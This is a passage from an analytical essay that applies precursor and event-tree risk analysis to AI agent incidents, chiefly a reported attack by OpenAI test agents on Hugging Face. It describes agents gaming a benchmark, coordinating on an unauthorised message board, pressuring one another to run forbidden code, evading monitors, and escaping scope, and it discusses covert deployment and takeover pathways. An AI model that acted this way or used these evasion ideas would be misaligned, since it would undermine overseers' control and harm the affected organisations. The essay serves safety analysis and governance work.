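According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the economist Samuel Hammond distinguishes AIs that misbehave from rogue AIs, which have escaped their servers and are acting to evade human control. By that standard, the July agents misbehaved but did not go rogue, because they kept running on OpenAI's computers and were mainly trying to pass a test.

Hammond distinguishes two further failures, escape and evasion, which need not occur together. A covert deployment inside OpenAI would evade human control without leaving the company's servers. An analyst should therefore give escape and evasion separate branches. Cotra's route requires only evasion.

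Other critics objected to the language of rogue AI. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, saw agents' tendency to ignore the suggested weakness as a sign of language models' unpredictability rather than of a rogue intelligence. Unpredictability may explain how one agent first strayed from its task, but it is a poor explanation for hundreds of agents dividing up work towards a shared aim for days. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argued that the real lesson was how self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. An event tree could help regulators avoid this by showing which barrier a proposed fix would strengthen.

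Astral Codex Ten criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the attack's limited harm as reassuring, and compares this to a cancer patient who relaxes because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison assumes that later incidents will be worse, which is part of the dispute. But precursor analysis supports the narrower point that the harm an event caused is a poor guide to how close it came to an accident.

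Astral Codex Ten also rejects claims that an openly available AI model defended Hugging Face. Hugging Face used the model to work out what had happened, so it should not count as a barrier that stopped the attack.

OpenAI described the incident both as a "warning shot" and as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* called it the clearest warning shot so far. Even if the combination was rare, that would not reduce the conditional accident probability, which takes the incident as given. Rarity would affect how often such incidents occur, but the record there is not encouraging, since agents created a new message board about a day after OpenAI restarted the tests.

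Some people at Anthropic took the incident as a warning about their own models. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, said the right response was to act as if it had happened to them.

### Where a change of motive belongs

The July agents were trying to get a good score, not to take over a company. Cotra thought another jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could motivate agents to work hard to keep a covert deployment going. An analyst has to decide whether such a jump is a further failure on the same tree or a different initiating event.

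The agents' aims shifted during the incident, which is some evidence for putting it on the same tree. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and sought access and credentials that could help the group. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ajeya Cotra describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Some had little to lose because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway, but one gave up a large remaining budget after other agents pressured it.

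Messages from other agents could also weaken an agent's restraint. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent gave permission and set a six-minute deadline. One persuasive message could affect many agents, so their willingness to refuse should not be counted as hundreds of independent barriers.

But agents that set out to gain control would probably behave differently. They would have reason to avoid a crowded message board, traffic heavy enough to crash a service, and written reasoning that openly discussed cheating. Monitors that would have caught the July agents might miss them. This is a good reason to treat an attempt to gain control as a different initiating event, with different failure probabilities for the same barriers.

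The best solution may be two trees. The July tree would have a branch for whether the agents acquire an aim that outlasts their tasks. If they do, the analyst would continue on a second tree, with probabilities suited to agents trying to stay hidden. For agents that had such an aim from the start, the analyst would begin on the second tree.

The analyst must also avoid counting motive more than once. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the agents acquire a lasting aim and, if they do, each of three remaining steps has an 80 per cent chance. The probability of takeover is:

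1/100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = about 1 in 200.

Agents that have the motive at the first step will probably still have it at the next, so an analyst should apply the 1 in 100 chance only once. Applying it to every step would reduce each step's probability from 80 per cent to 0.8 per cent. Multiplying those figures would give about 1 in 2 million, which is 10,000 times too low.

Nobody has good evidence for the 1 in 100 figure. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in different circumstances. The investigators also could not run the main research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Researchers could still test GPT-5.6 Sol, but it accounted for only about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

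### The four tests

Cotra's sequence only partly defines its end state. Analysts might disagree about when agents control a company, especially if the agents do most of the work but people still approve it. A lasting covert deployment, which is close to METR's end state, would be a better endpoint.

The sequence is better at naming further failures because it connects a real incident to a catastrophe through ordered steps, which neither Anthropic's pathways nor METR's chart does. But it mostly describes what the agents would do and leaves out many of the barriers they would meet. An analyst would need to add audits, physical shutdown of data centres and governments' own checks on the AI they use. The sequence also covers only one route to catastrophe, so an analyst could not use it to assess an attack on a hospital.

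It has no rule for classifying an observed event. The intrusion on 19 July could count as progress towards a covert deployment, as recruitment of a later model or as an attack on monitoring. Cotra classified the whole incident by judgement, and another analyst could reasonably classify it differently.

The sequence has no branch probabilities, though the incident provides some evidence for the early steps. Staff allowed a test to continue after one alert and took more than five hours to begin shutting down the tests after another. Two cases are too few for a reliable failure rate, but they are enough to reject an assumption that alerts lead to quick shutdowns. The first reactor study based one of its key failure rates on only eight events, so a modest number of well-documented incidents could yield usable probabilities for the early branches. They would help much less with the steps for control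 of a company or hard power, because no known incident has reached either.

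## What 22 incident reports record and leave out

A modest number of well-documented incidents could supply failure rates for the early branches of a tree, but the public record is not yet good enough. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) compares 22 incidents and 102 evaluations of AI agents, published between January 2025 and September 2026, against a model of how agents exceed their limits.

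### Three ways for a run to end

An agent works on a task by making attempts, such as commands or searches, up to a limit called its budget. Any attempt can end the run in one of three ways. The agent may complete the task within its permitted scope, or stop safely by declaring the task impossible or handing it to a person. It may also escape from scope, which means an action has an effect outside what the operator allowed. Otherwise the agent continues. An agent that tries something forbidden and fails also continues, and it may try again.

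An escape therefore requires a forbidden attempt and an environment that lets it through:

e = a × b.

Here e is the chance of escape on a given attempt, a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b is the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Halving a or b halves e. But a and b are not purely properties of the agent and the environment, respectively, because an agent may try more often where it sees an opening.

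Let s be the chance of completion on each attempt, g the chance of a safe stop, and h the total chance that the run ends, so h = s + g + e. To escape on the third attempt, an agent must first get through two attempts without any ending, which has a probability of (1 − h)². Adding up the chances for every attempt within a budget of K gives:

probability of escape = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)ᴷ].

Bouke's example has a budget of ten attempts and no safe stopping. If escape and completion each have a 1 per cent chance per attempt, the probability of escape is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 9 per cent. If each has a 10 per cent chance, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45 per cent. If the agents could continue indefinitely, half would escape in both cases, but after ten attempts most of the slower agents are still working. An escape rate is therefore hard to interpret without the budget. A company that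 would tolerate a 5 per cent chance of escape could allow the slower agent five attempts and the faster one none.

If the task is impossible, s is zero, and an agent that never stops will eventually escape unless b is zero or somebody intervenes. This makes safe stopping an important barrier. In one experiment that Bouke cites, letting GPT-5 flag a task for a person reduced its cheating from 54 to 9 per cent.

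### Where the ratio of 47 comes from

Bouke used figures from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack to compare tasks that models had solved with tasks that no model had solved. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

Suppose the agents discussed 100 tasks. Then 93 came from the 198 never-solved tasks, which is 47 per cent of them, and 7 came from the other 700, which is 1 per cent. The number discussed cancels out:

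(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) = 47.

Never-solved tasks were therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board. Agents may have made many more attempts at those tasks, and OpenAI did not publish how many, so an agent working on one was not necessarily 47 times as likely to break the rules on any given attempt.

"Never solved" is also an imperfect stand-in for "impossible within scope". The benchmark's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible within scope, but only 22 per cent had never been solved by any model. Models may have solved some tasks that could be solved only by a forbidden route.

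### The incident record

Twelve of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations, six in internal tests, three in training and one in ordinary use.

| What Bouke found | Incidents |
|---|---|
| An effect outside the permitted scope | 20 |
| Open network access from an environment meant to be isolated | 19 |
| An agent that continued instead of stopping | 13 |
| No clear information on whether the task was possible within scope | 9 |
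| Several agents sharing an improvised channel | 7 |
| A task that was impossible within scope | 6 |
| No information on whether the agent stopped | 5 |

The two incidents without an outside effect were experiments designed to keep any effect inside a sandbox.

Four incidents involved some kind of stop or escalation. Google's Gemini stopped in three intrusions after recognising that its targets were real. An Anthropic research model did the same, but only after it had broken in. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a configuration error blocked the attempt, and the model tried to give up seven more times. Someone who saw only the outcome might conclude that it was unwilling to stop. In the fourth incident, Claude contacted regulators and the media during a test, which Bouke counts as an escape because the operator had not authorised it.

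### Blocked attempts are the missing data

Developers usually write an incident report because something got through, so the 20 effects among 22 incidents do not mean that forbidden attempts succeed 91 per cent of the time. Twenty escapes could come from 25 attempts, a success rate of 80 per cent, or from 20,000, a rate of 0.1 per cent, and the reports would look the same. The first reactor study had to estimate the same kind of total for its equipment failures.

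Evaluations could supply the missing number because researchers control the environment and can log every attempt. Only 11 of the 102 evaluations clearly recorded blocked attempts separately from successful ones, and another 12 did so in part. In one experiment, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82 per cent of runs and succeeded in 41 per cent, so about half of the runs with an attempt led to an effect. In another, 23 of 25 runs included an attempt, and three of those 23 (13 per cent) succeeded. These are rates per run, and a run may contain several attempts, so they are not quite b.

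Safe stopping is also poorly recorded. Eighty-seven evaluations measured some kind of violation, but only 20 of those treated safe stopping as a distinct outcome. In 79 evaluations, researchers did not separate agents that ran out of budget from agents that failed. Researchers also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of work, so rates from different tests often cannot be compared. No evaluation recorded all the data required for the model.

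### How far to trust the counts

Bouke is the paper's only author, and one auditor extracted the data first. A second extractor then answered three questions about all 22 incidents without seeing the first answers. The two extractors agreed on 86 per cent of the answers about cooperation between agents, 77 per cent about safe stopping and 55 per cent about whether the task was possible. In most disagreements on the last question, one extractor inferred an answer and the other chose "unknown". The count of six impossible tasks is therefore less reliable than the count of 19 open networks might suggest.

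A second review covered 50 of the evaluations, including all those that released step-by-step records. The other 52 were read only once. The finding that no evaluation is complete holds even if every unclear answer is counted in the evaluation's favour.

The total of 22 also depends on what counts as one incident. Gemini's three intrusions share an entry, as do several cases from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, while Anthropic's four break-ins each have their own. The audit covers only what its search found in public sources. Bouke also chose the questions to suit his own model.

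### The first branch and nothing after it

The model ends a run when an agent escapes. Uploading a file to a public website in order to cite it counts as an escape, and so does the agents' attack on Hugging Face. The model has no steps between either event and a catastrophe. It also leaves out the Anthropic research model's late decision to stop, which a precursor analyst would count as a barrier that held.

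Bouke's probability of escape helps estimate how often initiating events will occur. Once an agent has escaped, the analyst instead needs the probability that monitoring, shutdown and other later barriers would fail, which the model does not provide.

The value of b is more useful when a barrier has held. Suppose an agent tries to reach the internet and a firewall stops it. The attempt has happened, so its probability is 1, and b is the chance that the attempt would have succeeded. If b is 13 per cent and later barriers would fail 1 time in 100, the conditional accident probability is about 1 in 770. A company that discards its records of blocked attempts loses the evidence of this near miss and the data for estimating b.

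One attempt may also be a poor guide to what a group would do. If ten of the slower agents in Bouke's example work independently, the chance that at least one escapes is about 62 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 9 to 91 per cent if their behaviour is linked.

### Reporting as in aviation

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September brief on the Hugging Face attack, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. Bouke goes further than the brief, writing that the panel called for the kind of incident reporting used in aviation and medicine. The panel did argue that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Qinghua Lu, a panel member quoted in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of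 Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said incident reporting had helped other industries manage risk, but warned that existing practices may not be enough for more capable agents.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the attack mainly as a failure of model alignment rather than corporate oversight. The 19 open networks lend this some support, because companies could have closed them regardless of what their agents were inclined to do. But nobody can tell from the record which factor mattered more, because it's not known how often the agents tried.

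Aviation encourages reporting partly by protecting people who report. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom*, a pilot describes sending a report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The system protected the pilot's identity and gave limited immunity for an accidental violation. American nuclear plants, by contrast, must report by law.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most hazards first but have the least incentive to disclose them. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) includes a warning that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information. For now, much depends on voluntary disclosure, such as the first reports under a framework that OpenAI set up for itself, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In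 transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

### Whether a near miss is an incident

A precursor programme depends on near misses, but the main definitions of an AI incident treat them differently. The table follows the comparison in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

| Definition | Are near misses included? |
|---|---|
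| AI Incident Database, a public collection | Yes, it covers "near harm" |
| OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | No, an incident must lead to harm |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No, harm must have occurred |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Mostly no, with an exception for some deception by models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California |

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition but notes that no consensus existed as of July 2025.

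California's exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The state's rule on stolen or copied model weights is narrower because it applies only if somebody dies or is injured. A model could therefore copy itself to an outside server, completing one of Anthropic's eight pathways, without triggering that rule. By contrast, a reactor operator has to report a failed safety system even if it wasn't needed.

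The largest known incident may therefore have been exempt. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the attack probably fell below the thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and that even if it had met them, those states' laws would have required little more than a summary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed, which the company used only internally.

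A company running thousands of agents would overwhelm a regulator if it reported every near miss. In one test that Bouke cites, agents ran into a blocked action in 33 per cent of 2,051 trials. The company could instead submit totals for routine blocked attempts, and write full reports when a barrier failed, was missing or held only by luck.

### Escalation criteria on ten cases

Somebody would still have to decide which reports deserve attention. Gomez and colleagues designed eight criteria for deciding whether to escalate an incident for international coordination, alert others to it, or discard it. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether the incident is in scope, and whether it is one of a few types that always require escalation, such as loss of developer control. They also cover links to earlier incidents, severity, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near misses.

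The team tried the criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. Four of the cases show how the criteria handle different kinds of evidence:

- State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries. This led to immediate escalation.
- Researchers found an exposed database containing 1.5 million access tokens for Moltbook, an AI agent platform. Little harm had occurred, but the near-miss criterion produced an alert.
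- A coding agent researched and publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work. This was the loss-of-control case, and it led only to an alert.
- Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the criteria discarded the case.

The ricin result shows a risk in asking about causation first. Investigators may need months to establish what an AI contributed, so a programme should keep such a case open. The criterion on links to earlier incidents is more promising. It could have connected the May and July events at OpenAI, because agents used the same internal service in both.

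Ten cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and Gomez and colleagues judged the results of their own framework. The near-miss criterion also covers only whether the same failure could affect other systems, not which further failures would have caused a disaster, so it can flag two near misses without showing which came closer to one.

### What a precursor programme would need to collect

Bouke proposes a minimum standard for incident reports and a more detailed step-by-step record for evaluations. A precursor programme would need most of this, as well as some information about what happened after an escape.

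| Information | Why an analyst needs it | In Bouke's proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden attempts, including blocked ones | To estimate how often isolation fails | Yes, in the step-by-step record |
| Whether the task was possible and the agent could stop | To identify the initiating event and any missing barrier | Yes |
| Dates of the event, detection and disclosure | To estimate how quickly people respond | Yes |
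| How long a weakness existed or monitoring was off | To calculate risk when no agent exploited it | No |
| Which later barriers worked, failed or were never needed | To fill in the rest of the tree | Only a brief note of detection, recovery or stopping |

Dates can show a slow response even when little else is known. In one case, an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

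Automated logs would not capture everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. An agent that hides its actions would also make both forbidden attempts and escapes look rarer than they are.

### How the audit does on the four tests

Bouke's end state is clear if the operator has written down what the agent may do, because two analysts could then agree that an action had an effect outside those limits. But this end state covers everything from a misplaced file to a major attack, so it is much further from catastrophe than core damage is from a radioactive release.

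The model includes the failures that lead to an escape: the agent does not stop, it attempts a forbidden action, and the environment does not block it. It includes none of the later failures that would have to occur before an accident. The escalation criteria don't fill this gap, because they sort incidents by their features and don't describe how one could lead to an accident.

The rules for placing an event are good because they distinguish a blocked attempt from an escape, and an agent that would not stop from one that was unable to. The second extractor's answers show that the rules work less well when developers leave out basic facts, a problem that more complete reports could fix.

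Bouke supplies a sound way to estimate the first few branch probabilities but almost no estimates. Companies could start producing estimates from their own logs, since each blocked attempt is a test of a barrier. They would all have to define an attempt the same way and report the total number of attempts, or outsiders would again see only the failures.
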